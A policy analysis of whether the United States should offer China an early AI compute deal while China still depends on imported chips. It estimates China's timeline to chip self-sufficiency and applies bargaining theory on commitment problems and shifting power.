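# Offering a chip-dependent rival an early AI deal before it can make its own chips

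## A supplier whose leverage will not last

The most capable artificial intelligence systems run on specialised chips, and the firms that make the critical parts of those chips are mostly in the United States and a few places aligned with it. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of the best chips to China. It could offer to let China have more of them in return for limits on how China develops AI. But China is building its own chip industry, and as that industry improves, the American offer becomes worth less to China. One possible response is to make China a generous offer early, while the chips still matter to it.

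This report uses general terms because the same problem could arise between other countries. The *supplier* is the state that controls the rival's access to advanced AI chips, today the United States with its allies. The *rival* is the state that depends on those chips while it builds its own industry, today China. An *AI compute deal* gives the rival chips or computing access in exchange for accepting limits or checks on its AI development. *Leverage* is how much worse off the rival is when the supplier withholds chips. It runs out at *self-sufficiency*, when the rival's own chips meet its needs well enough that a cut-off no longer changes its decisions. The *build time* is the time left until then. A rival with a great many mediocre chips and plenty of electricity might become self-sufficient well before it could match the supplier's best chips.

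### What the chips do and who makes them

AI chips do enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Developers need thousands of them working together for months to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well, and they need chips again to run the finished model each time somebody uses it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, 10,000 times the figure for GPT-2, and thought another 10,000-fold increase possible by 2030, in a data centre with tens of millions of chips. His case for governing AI through chips assumes that this growth continues to drive progress. If better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, made large stocks of top chips less necessary, the supplier would have less leverage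 even if its controls worked well.

AI chips depend on companies in several countries. American firms such as Nvidia and AMD design the processors, and American software firms sell the design tools. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* puts the US share of this stage at 85% and China's at 5%. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures about 90% of advanced chips. It needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuits, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells them. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix supply fast memory, which TSMC mounts beside the processor on a thin base of silicon. A shortage of any component can delay the whole chip, and this mounting step was the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*.

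Japan's role in the chip supply chain gets less attention. Japanese firms hold 84% of the market for one family of tools that deposit thin layers on silicon, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, and 53% of the market for advanced photomasks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern. American firms hold 90% of the market for machines that rapidly heat silicon wafers at several stages of manufacturing. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three manufacturers worldwide, while each of the goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59.

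### How export controls turn this into leverage

An export control requires a firm to get a government licence before it sends a listed product to a listed destination. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government also claims authority over chips that foreign plants make with US technology, so a Taiwanese factory may need an American licence to fill a Chinese order.

The controls cover both chips and the machines that make them. Refusing to sell chips hurts the rival now, which gives the supplier leverage. Refusing to sell the machines preserves that leverage by lengthening the time the rival needs to start making its own chips. The United States cannot cut off the machines alone, because Dutch and Japanese firms sell some of them. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported that senators have proposed bills to compel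 those two allies to match US restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers, which suggests that the allies' restrictions do not yet fully match. The supplier is therefore a coalition, and its leverage will last only as long as its members agree on the controls.

The controls have grown since October 2022, though "in fits and starts", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into tiers for licensing. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 Washington eased licensing for Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip, and in November Nvidia disclosed, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping such chips to China, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved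 AI chips to China* (2026).

A supplier's leverage depends on leaks as much as on rules, because a rival that can smuggle chips or rent them abroad loses less when the supplier refuses to sell. US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and it has sold Chinese firms computing time on chips in Southeast Asian data centres. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts such rentals. It requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide computing power above a set threshold to companies headquartered in China. The rule also extends licensing to sales in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the US government sees a risk of diversion.

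Congress may go further. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that by December 4, House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. One would bar the sale of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation ahead of the H200, to China for at least 18 months. None of the three is law yet. If the Blackwell ban passes, a president who wanted to include those chips in a deal would probably have to persuade Congress as well as Beijing.

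### What a deal could exchange

The supplier could offer chips, cloud access or relief from controls on chipmaking machines, and some of these are easier to take back than others. The rival keeps any chips it is sent, though they lose value as better ones appear. With cloud access, the rival's companies rent computing power in data centres outside its territory, and the supplier can end that in a day. Relief from controls is the hardest to reverse, because the rival keeps both the machines and what its engineers learn from them. It also shortens the time the rival needs to make its own chips, so the supplier loses leverage faster by offering machines than by offering computing time.

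In return, the supplier could ask the rival not to conduct any training run above an agreed amount of computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how one government could check another's compliance. Inspectors would first locate the chips by visiting data centres, counting the chips there and installing cameras. They would then rule out sites that could not support a large run. At the remaining sites, they would check that the chips were doing other work, for instance by re-running a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. Another method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but a very slow link to the outside, which could send answers to users but could not support training a large model with other groups.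 A deal could also include tests of finished models, with safeguards to prove that the tested model is the one in use.

Scher and Thiergart judge that physical inspections could start at once, but that the vast majority of the methods they survey need years of research first, and they assume governments with strong political will. An early deal would therefore depend heavily on foreign inspectors inside the rival's data centres, which is a lot to ask of any government. An early deal would, however, make it easier to count the rival's chips. While the rival imports them, the supplier knows roughly how many the rival has, apart from any that are smuggled. Once the rival makes its own, an accurate count also requires access to its factories.

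The two governments could also act together against the spread of dangerous models, by protecting model files from theft or by keeping advanced chips from states and groups that neither trusts. One version is Belfield's idea of a chip counterpart to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only states with certified AI regulation could import advanced chips. Joint action may be the easiest request for the rival to accept, because it has its own reasons to want it.

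Washington and Beijing have so far kept talks on AI safety largely separate from their disputes over chips. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On November 19 Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The disputes over chips and export controls stayed open (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026), and the rule on rented computing power took effect on the day of the meeting. An AI compute deal would link the safety talks to the chip disputes.

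### The argument for offering more now

The argument for early generosity is that the supplier's leverage is falling, so it will get worse terms later. On this view, it should offer more now to reach a deal while the rival still needs its chips. But the rival can see the same trend, and may wait for better terms or demand them immediately.

People on both sides accept something like the first step. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few H200s as it tried to build its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the Chinese state-linked *Global Times*, Tao (2026) cites Chinese analysts who think that stricter American rules might cost China some high-end computing power, but that the country's demand for cheap AI might speed its switch to home-made chips. An American official has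 reason to stress China's lag, while a Chinese state-linked paper has reason to stress its progress, and neither gives a date. Leverage also need not fall smoothly. American chips are improving too, and Tao relays a CNBC report that tighter access to Nvidia's chips, together with curbs on copying from American models, could widen the gap between the best American and Chinese models through 2027. If leverage rises before it falls, the supplier has less reason to hurry.

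In bargaining theory, a side's *no-deal payoff* is what it gets if the two sides reach no agreement, and so the least it will accept in one. For example, someone with a dealer's firm offer of $8,000 for her car will not sell it to a neighbour for $7,500. The rival's no-deal payoff includes both the years when controls leave it short of chips and the years after it becomes self-sufficient, when the controls no longer hold it back. A rival that expects those later years soon, and cares about them, will want generous terms today even if it is short of chips. The third step of the argument can therefore undo the second, because an offer that seems generous given the rival's present shortage may seem poor once the rival considers its prospects.

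Even if the rival accepts, the supplier faces a *commitment problem*, in which a deal both sides want fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it and nobody can stop it. For example, a restaurant owner would teach a cook her recipes if he stayed for ten years, and he would promise to stay. But if no contract can stop him from opening his own restaurant once he knows the recipes, she won't teach him. Similarly, the rival's promise to limit AI training is believable while the supplier can punish a breach by withholding chips, but much less believable once the rival can make its own.

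Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* analyses a general form of this problem. Two sides divide a stream of benefits while power shifts from one to the other. They can agree on today's shares but cannot bind themselves to future ones. The rising side can credibly promise at most everything available today plus whatever the declining side will still be strong enough to demand tomorrow. If power shifts fast enough, that is too little, and the declining side prefers a damaging fight now, even though neither side is hiding anything from the other. Powell's cases are wars, coups and party politics. In the chip dispute, the nearest equivalent to a fight is a harder cut-off, in which the supplier loses sales and the rival loses computing power. Powell concedes that the shift must be larger than everything the two sides would gain by agreeing, which may look implausible,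 so falling leverage alone does not show that a bargain will fail.

The supplier also has a commitment problem. If the rival slows its chip programme in exchange for imports, it becomes easier to hurt, and a later American government could cut it off. Washington's changes of course since 2022 give Beijing reason to take that risk seriously.

The timing of a deal's benefits affects both problems. *Front-loading* means giving the other side most of the benefits early, as an employer does with a large signing bonus. *Back-loading* means keeping most of them for later and delivering them while the other side keeps complying, as with a yearly bonus for staff who have stayed. A front-loaded deal suits a rival that distrusts the supplier, because the rival gets most of the chips early, but it leaves the supplier little to withhold afterwards. A back-loaded deal leaves the supplier something to withhold,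 but only for as long as the rival still wants it, and the rival has to trust that the later benefits will come.

For the limits to hold once the rival can make its own chips, the deal would have to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that each side would prefer to keep it at every date without an outside enforcer. Two neighbours who take turns driving their children to school have such an arrangement. Either could stop any morning, but neither does, because whoever stopped would soon be driving every day. The case for a generous early offer depends on finding a similar incentive for both the supplier and a rival that no longer needs its chips.

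A government that is designing such an offer, or judging somebody else's, has to answer these questions in turn:

1. How long is the build time, and how wide is the uncertainty around it?
2. How does the deal available now compare, for each side, with the one available later?
3. What would the supplier have to pay for the rival to slow its own chip programme?
4. Will the rival accept, wait or ask for more?
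5. After self-sufficiency, what would still give the rival a reason to comply?
6. Should the supplier make an early offer outright, attach conditions to it, or tighten controls instead?

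## Estimating when the rival will no longer need imported chips

The build time ends when the rival becomes self-sufficient in chips. Analysts can't observe this directly, so they look at the share of the rival's home market that its own chips serve, the quality of each chip, and the total computing power that its factories produce. They also ask whether that total is enough to train a frontier model, one about as capable as the best in the world. China seems close to self-sufficiency by market share, but seems to be falling further behind in total computing power.

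### Share of the home market

Nvidia had about 95% of China's advanced AI chip market before the export controls, according to its chief executive, Jensen Huang (quoted in ABC News, *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026). Its share has since dropped a long way, partly because Washington restricts sales and partly because Beijing discourages purchases, but estimates of the drop vary.

The research firm IDC counts the chips that each company ships. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* gives IDC's figures for 2025, and TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives those for the first half of 2026. ABC News also cites the brokerage Bernstein. Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (2026) gives forecasts from another research firm, TrendForce.

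| Analyst | What the figure covers | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | Nvidia's share of AI chips shipped in China | 55% | 34% (January to June) |
| Bernstein | Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market | about 40% | about 8% (forecast) |
| TrendForce | All foreign firms' share of China's AI server market | 34% | 21% (forecast) |

By August 2026, TrendForce expected Chinese chips to take 90% of the home market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Huang had said in May that Nvidia's share was zero, and Tom's Hardware adds that the company officially shipped no new AI chips to Chinese customers in the first half of the year. Yet IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips in those six months. Smuggling may explain some of them. According to *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, IDC did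 not specify which Nvidia products it counted or whether they included the powerful B200 and B300.

China's shift away from imported chips is clearer than how much it still depends on them. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, shipped 572,000 in the first half of 2026, up from a little over 300,000 a year earlier, while Nvidia's shipments fell by 44%. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments.

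Market share is still a poor guide to self-sufficiency, because it measures what Chinese companies bought, not what they needed. The technology analyst Rui Ma told ABC News that demand for AI chips in China exceeds supply. Counting chips also gives a weak chip the same weight as a strong one, and the overall share hides large differences between uses. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported in July that Nvidia still dominated the most demanding work even though Chinese chips already had more than half the market.

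### Quality per chip

McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* compared Nvidia's and Huawei's chips in December 2025. It used total processing performance, a measure in US export rules that reflects how many calculations a chip can complete per second. The best American chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best by this measure, and McGuire expected the gap to reach 17 times by the second half of 2027. He is a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and worked on the export controls in the Biden White House, so he has a stake in their success.

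The forecast compares the product plans that Huawei and Nvidia published in 2025. According to McGuire, Huawei's problem is manufacturing. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC cannot buy the most advanced machines, so it has stayed at 7-nanometre technology. Nvidia last used that generation for the A100, released in 2020.

Huawei has since moved up the launch of its Ascend 960, the first Huawei chip that McGuire expected to beat Nvidia's H200. The chip was due in the last quarter of 2027, but in September 2026 the company said it would launch one version, the 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027 and another in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). If Huawei meets the new schedule, the gap in 2027 should be less than 17-fold. But it may not be able to make many of these chips. Huawei admitted at the same event that supply could not keep up, according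 to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

Huawei's current chip, the Ascend 950PR, performs somewhere between Nvidia's H100 and H200, which launched in 2022 and 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, written in 2025, compared Huawei's Ascend 910C with Nvidia's B200 and found that the gap in raw speed had shrunk from about ten times in 2018 to about three. Whether the gap is closing therefore depends on the starting year and the chips compared. Nvidia's chips are also still improving. By Nvidia's own figures, its new Rubin design does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation.

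A rival can make up for weak chips by using more of them. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, argued this when the writer Sebastian Mallaby visited the company in 2026. Data centres, unlike phones, have room for the extra chips. According to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, one large Huawei system needed about twice as much silicon and memory as Nvidia's equivalent to reach the same performance. A country with abundant electricity can accept this inefficiency, so the estimate depends on how many chips the rival can make.

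### Total computing power produced

McGuire estimated each company's total computing power by multiplying the number of chips it makes by the performance of each chip. In his most generous case for Huawei, it makes 2 million chips in 2026 while Nvidia makes 6.75 million. That is 30% of Nvidia's output by count but only about 4% by computing power, because the average Nvidia chip is roughly seven times as powerful. For 2027, the same case has Huawei making 4 million chips to Nvidia's 10 million, which is 40% by count and 2% by computing power.

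McGuire repeated the 4% figure in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a 2026 conversation with Mallaby, and said it reflected "the most generous assumptions". His middle case assumes half as many Huawei chips and gives under 3%, falling to 1% in 2027. IDC's count makes the middle case look more realistic for 2026. If Huawei ships as many chips in the second half of the year as in the first, it will reach about 1.1 million, close to the 1 million in the middle case. Epoch AI's own estimate also put Huawei below 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026.

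Comparing only Huawei with Nvidia leaves out other producers in both countries. Four other Chinese firms (T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon) together had 19% of the Chinese market in the first half of 2026, against Huawei's 28%. The other American producers are much larger. Analysts often measure chips in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power. Broadcom's shipments of the chips it makes with Google reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of all the computing power available to China, 2.7 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents. One comes from counting chips and the other from adding up the work that Chinese companies do with them.

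#### Why memory matters more than processors

In 2025 Huawei's scarcest component was fast memory. McGuire reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis thought Huawei might get as many as 1.5 million processor dies but would have enough memory to finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips.

SMIC's yield, the fraction of its dies that work, is low enough to limit the supply of processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei still can't match Nvidia on AI chips, says CFR report*. TSMC also illicitly made nearly 3 million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, and Huawei may not get such help again. But SMIC is expanding. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC's advanced factories would process 60,000 silicon wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025. If those factories made only Huawei's AI chips, they could produce tens of millions of dies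 a year.

Chinese memory production is further behind. Downing (2026) reported on November 25, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese company yet mass-produced high-bandwidth memory, the type that AI chips use. Huawei was shipping some under its own name without disclosing who had made it. Huawei has also relied on stockpiled foreign memory, smuggled memory and slower substitutes, all of which Epoch AI counted in its estimate.

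This makes the build time harder to predict. If a Chinese company learns to make this memory in volume, Huawei could finish several times as many chips within a year or two, because the processors would already be available. A forecast that extends the current growth rate would miss that jump, and would also miss a fall in output if Huawei used up its stockpile first.

### Enough to train a frontier model

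A rival needs to make only enough chips for its own purposes, even if that is less than the supplier's total output. Its most demanding purpose is training a frontier model. The computing power this takes has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to McGuire, so a stock of chips that is ample now can soon be too small.

Suppose the rival's chips could handle ten frontier training runs at once today, and the computing power of its stock doubles every year. If each run needs 4.2 times as much computing power as the year before, the rival could handle about five runs after one year, two after two years and one after three. In the fourth year it could not finish even one in the usual time. But if each run's needs only doubled each year, the rival could keep handling ten indefinitely.

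McGuire thinks something like the first case is possible. He told Mallaby that by 2027 or 2028 China might not have enough computing power to complete a frontier run in a reasonable time if the United States does not sell it many chips. The number of chips a country has in one place also matters. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

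Chinese models have nevertheless stayed close to American ones. Mallaby put them three to six months behind. One reason is *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on a better model's answers and so avoids some of the cost of producing training data. Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad, at least until the new American rule of November 2026. Both methods help companies train models with fewer chips of their own. They help less with serving hundreds of millions of users, which takes many chips no matter how the developer trained the model.

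Self-sufficiency may therefore come at different times for different purposes. A government that wants AI for offices, factories and the army might be content with domestic chips years before a laboratory trying to build the world's best model would be. Mallaby compares this with Huawei's phones, which sell well although the company lost access to the best chips. McGuire replies that phone chips are smaller and easier to make, so "good enough" is harder to reach in AI.

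### How home-market share can rise while the gap widens

A rival can make a growing share of its own chips while falling further behind the supplier in computing power. Suppose the rival installs 100 units of computing power in one year, 40 from its own factories and 60 from imports, while the supplier installs 1,000. The supplier then blocks most sales, and the next year the rival makes 54 units and imports 6. Its own chips now supply 90% of its home market, up from 40%. But it has installed only 60 units, and if the supplier has doubled its own figure to 2,000, the rival has gone from installing 10% as much as the supplier to 3%.

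Export controls can thus raise the rival's share of its home market by removing imports. The resulting 90% is a sign of self-sufficiency only if buyers have enough chips. If they don't, the share is high mostly because the supplier has stopped selling.

Once imports are close to zero, the supplier has few sales left to stop, so threatening to stop them gives it little leverage. But an offer to resume sales can be worth more than before, because the shortage has grown. McGuire estimated that importing 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own chipmakers could produce in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. By that estimate, the supplier still has a lot to offer. The offer loses value as Chinese companies rewrite their software for Huawei's chips and become less willing to switch back.

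Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of the country's total computing power. Better enforcement against smuggling could therefore increase the supplier's leverage even while the rival's own factories improve.

### What each side believes about the date

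Neither government will know the true build time when they negotiate, so each will act on its own estimate. Suppose the rival loses 10 units of benefit for every year without imported chips, ignoring for now that it may care less about later years. If the supplier expects the shortage to last five years, it will think access to its chips is worth 50 units to the rival. If the rival expects two years, it will value the same access at 20. The supplier will then think it generous to offer access in exchange for limits that set the rival back 30 units, but the rival will expect a net loss and refuse, even if the supplier's forecast is right.

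Chinese leaders have heard optimistic claims about chip self-sufficiency. In February 2025 Ren told President Xi that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed for over 70% self-sufficiency across the whole chip supply chain by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. This target covers ordinary chips as well as AI chips, and Ren's company benefits from state support. He Hui, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told ABC News in 2026 that China "now believes in its own self-sufficiency". McGuire, however, suspects that Chinese officials know how short of chips they are and hide the shortage as a bargaining tactic.

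Both governments have reason to slant their public statements, so spending is better evidence. China has drafted a $295 billion plan for a national network of AI data centres that would run on 80% domestic chips, according to Tom's Hardware. This would be a large risk if Beijing expected those chips to stay poor, but it might take that risk because it no longer trusts the supplier to sell. The plan is therefore only partial evidence of what Beijing expects.

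The supplier therefore needs to estimate both when the rival expects to stop needing imported chips and when it actually will. The rival's expectation helps determine which offers it will accept, while the actual date determines how long the supplier can punish a breach by withholding chips.

### Three scenarios

Careful people can arrive at very different dates because the result depends heavily on the growth rates they assume. Suppose that domestic chips meet a third of the rival's needs today. If production grows by a factor *s* each year and needs grow by a factor *d*, supply catches up after *T* years, where *T* = ln 3 ÷ ln(*s*/*d*). If production grows 2.5-fold a year and needs grow 1.5-fold, supply catches up in about two years. If needs double each year, it takes about five years, and if they grow 2.25-fold, about ten. If needs also grow 2.5-fold, supply never catches up. These inputs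 are invented, and the real ones are also hard to estimate.

**China stops needing imported chips in about two years, by late 2028.** In this scenario, Chinese companies start making high-bandwidth memory in volume during 2027, SMIC expands as SemiAnalysis expects, and Huawei launches the Ascend 960 on time. China also accepts models slightly behind the best, so its need for chips grows slowly. This scenario would look more likely if engineers who take apart new Huawei chips regularly found Chinese memory inside, or if a leading Chinese laboratory trained its main model entirely on Chinese chips. Large exports by Huawei would also be evidence for it, provided that Chinese buyers no longer had to wait for chips. A further rise in home-market share would be weak evidence unless total computing power rose too.

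In this scenario, China needs imported chips for **about five more years, until late 2031**. Memory production grows slowly. SMIC remains well behind TSMC, and China makes up for weaker chips by using more of them and more electricity. In 2025, the AI Futures Project thought China might make significant amounts of its own chips in the early 2030s if American enforcement stayed mediocre. Steady growth in Huawei's output would support this scenario, as would Chinese models staying about as far behind as they are now.

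**In the ten-year scenario, China needs imported chips until about late 2036.** The United States and its allies restrict machines, components and repairs together, and they enforce the rules. Frontier training keeps requiring several times more computing power each year, and China wants to keep up. The AI Futures Project thought robust enforcement could delay Chinese independence until the late 2030s. This scenario would look more likely if Huawei's output stalled once its stockpiled memory ran out, or if Chinese models fell from a few months behind to well over a year behind. A Chinese machine that could replace ASML's in volume production, or a split between Washington and its allies, would be strong evidence against it.

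The evidence up to December 2026 fits the five-year scenario best. The two-year scenario would require a rapid increase in production of a type of memory that no Chinese company was making in volume in late November. The ten-year scenario would require firmer and more consistent enforcement than the United States has managed since 2022. Memory production in 2027 is probably the most useful indicator to watch, because a breakthrough there could bring the date forward by several years.

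## Comparing the deal available now with the deal available later

If China needs imported chips until about 2031, Washington has several years to bargain, but its position will probably weaken over that time. It could agree to lasting terms now or renegotiate whenever the balance of bargaining power changes. Simple arithmetic shows what Washington could gain by settling early and why China might later abandon the deal.

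### A bargain in two periods

Suppose the two governments have to divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The prize stands for everything they disagree about, such as how strictly the rival limits its AI training and how many chips it gets in return. A supplier with a share of 1 gets everything it wants. For now, assume both sides care equally about the two periods.

A side's *strength* is the share it would expect to end up with if the two sides failed to agree, before subtracting its losses from the dispute. The supplier's strength is 0.7 now, while the rival badly needs chips, and 0.4 later, when the rival can make more of its own. The rival's strength is the remainder, 0.3 now and 0.6 later. Each side loses 0.1 per period if they fail to agree, because the supplier loses sales and the rival loses computing power. These numbers are illustrative.

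Without a deal now, the supplier would get 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, so it will refuse any smaller share. The rival would get 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so it will refuse any deal that gives the supplier more than 0.8. Both therefore prefer a deal if the supplier's share is between 0.6 and 0.8. For the later period, the same calculation gives a range of 0.3 to 0.5.

| | Now | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's strength | 0.7 | 0.4 |
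| Least the supplier will accept | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Least the rival will accept | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Possible shares for the supplier | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Midpoint | 0.7 | 0.4 |

If they bargain separately in each period and settle at the midpoint, the supplier gets 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 in total and the rival gets 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9. If they instead sign a single binding deal that gives the supplier 0.55 in each period, the totals are the same. In this simplest form of the early concession, the supplier takes 0.15 less now in exchange for 0.15 more later.

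When the totals are equal, the flat deal is attractive only if the two sides weigh the periods differently. The supplier may care more about later limits, because later models will be more capable and perhaps more dangerous, while the rival may be more eager to have chips now. Suppose the rival values a later gain at only 0.8 of the same gain today. Separate deals are then worth 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.78 to it, and the flat deal is worth 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.81. The rival does better with the flat deal, and a supplier that weighs the two periods equally loses nothing.

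But if the supplier is the impatient side, the flat deal is worse for it than separate deals. A supplier that weighted later gains at 0.8 would value separate deals at 1.02 and the flat deal at 0.99. A government that expects to lose office before the later period might well give later gains this little weight.

### Why the rival would leave

In the second period, the rival gets 0.45 if it stays in the flat deal and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 if it leaves. So it leaves, and the supplier gets 0.55 + 0.3 = 0.85 over the two periods, less than the 1.1 it could have had from separate deals.

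The rival might only need to threaten to leave the deal. The two sides might then settle on 0.4, the midpoint of the later range. That would give the supplier 0.95 in total, and it would have got nothing in return for the 0.15 it conceded in the first period. This could happen even if the rival's leaders were sincere when they signed, because their incentives could be different five years later.

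A flat share of 0.55 lies outside both ranges. It is less than the supplier could get now by refusing, and more than the rival will be willing to give it later. No flat share lies in both ranges, because the least the supplier will accept now (0.6) is more than the most it can expect to keep later (0.5). A flat share can suit both sides in both periods only if the supplier's strength falls by no more than the two sides would together lose by disagreeing. Here it falls by 0.3, and their combined loss would be 0.2.

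If each side lost 0.15 instead of 0.1 by failing to agree, the ranges would widen to 0.55–0.85 now and 0.25–0.55 later, and a flat share of 0.55 would just fit both. This suggests that a supplier who wants a lasting deal should think at least as hard about what the rival would lose by leaving as about how generous to be at the start.

A smaller early concession could work even with the original costs. Suppose the supplier takes 0.6 now and 0.5 later. The totals are still 1.1 and 0.9, but the rival now gets 0.5 in the second period, exactly what it would get by leaving. The supplier can therefore move about 0.1 into the future without giving the rival a reason to leave, compared with 0.15 under the flat deal. This leaves no room for error, though. If the rival's strength is 0.65 rather than 0.6, it can get 0.55 by leaving, and the deal fails. Additional periods could give the rival more reason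 to stay, depending on how much it values them.

### In the standard models, the rising side pays

Political scientists developed this kind of analysis to explain why governments fight wars even when they understand that they could reach an agreement that would leave all of them better off. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes how textbooks came to treat war as a failure of bargaining in this sense.

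Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) models a rising state that proposes how to divide a prize in each period and a declining state that either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war imposes its preferred division from then on. The rising state becomes stronger after the first period, which creates a commitment problem. If even the whole first-period prize would not make up for the bad terms to come, the declining state attacks at once. It does so because it "fears the peace it will have to accept", even if it does not expect the other side ever to attack.

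Fearon's main illustration is Germany in 1914, whose leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. A stronger Russia could have pursued a bolder policy in the Balkans without attacking anybody, because Austria would have had to accept it. Russia might have wished to promise moderation, but nobody would have believed it. Fearon thinks this made German leaders more willing to risk war, though he doesn't claim that it caused the war.

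*The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) describes how the declining side can lock in a share of future benefits by fighting while it is still strong. To prevent this, the rising side has to buy it off, so the payment goes in the same direction as in Fearon's model.

Applied to chips, these models imply that China would make large concessions to the United States now, in return for Washington not fully using its temporary advantage. Under the advice to make an early, generous offer, the United States makes the concessions instead. The results differ because, without a deal, the declining side in Fearon's and Powell's models can act now and keep its current strength permanently, whereas the supplier's strength in the two-period bargain above falls to 0.4 whatever it does, so it can only hope to soften the decline.

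Suppose the supplier could lock in its strength of 0.7 for both periods with a one-time loss of 0.1. It would then get 1.4 − 0.1 = 1.3, compared with only 1.1 from the flat deal, so it would be foolish to offer that deal, let alone a more generous one. The rival would have to offer the supplier at least 1.3 in total, for example 0.8 now and 0.5 later. Anybody who recommends early generosity is therefore assuming, often without saying so, that the supplier can't lock in its advantage without a large loss.

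### When even the whole prize is not enough

If the supplier can lock in its current advantage, the rival may be unable to offer enough to prevent it. With two periods, Powell's argument reduces to a short condition, which assumes that whoever fights bears a single cost. The supplier's strength is *p(high)* now and *p(low)* later.

1. By fighting now, the supplier gets *p(high)* in both periods, or 2*p(high)* minus its own cost.
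2. The most that the rival can give up today is the whole prize, 1.
3. The rival could fight in the second period and get 1 − *p(low)* minus its own cost. It can't credibly promise to accept less than this, so the most it can promise the supplier for the second period is *p(low)* plus the rival's cost.
4. The supplier fights if the payoff in step 1 exceeds everything in steps 2 and 3. Putting the strengths and costs on one side, the bargain must break down if **2*p(high)* − *p(low)* − total costs > 1**.

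If fighting costs each side 0.1, the total cost is 0.2. The table compares the original numbers with a steeper decline, from 0.9 to 0.3.

| Supplier's strength, now and later | Supplier's payoff from fighting | Most the rival can credibly offer | 2*p(high)* − *p(low)* − costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | A deal exists |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 | No deal exists |

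If the supplier had to pay its 0.1 again in the second period, the figures in the fourth column would be 0.7 and 1.2, and the results would be the same.

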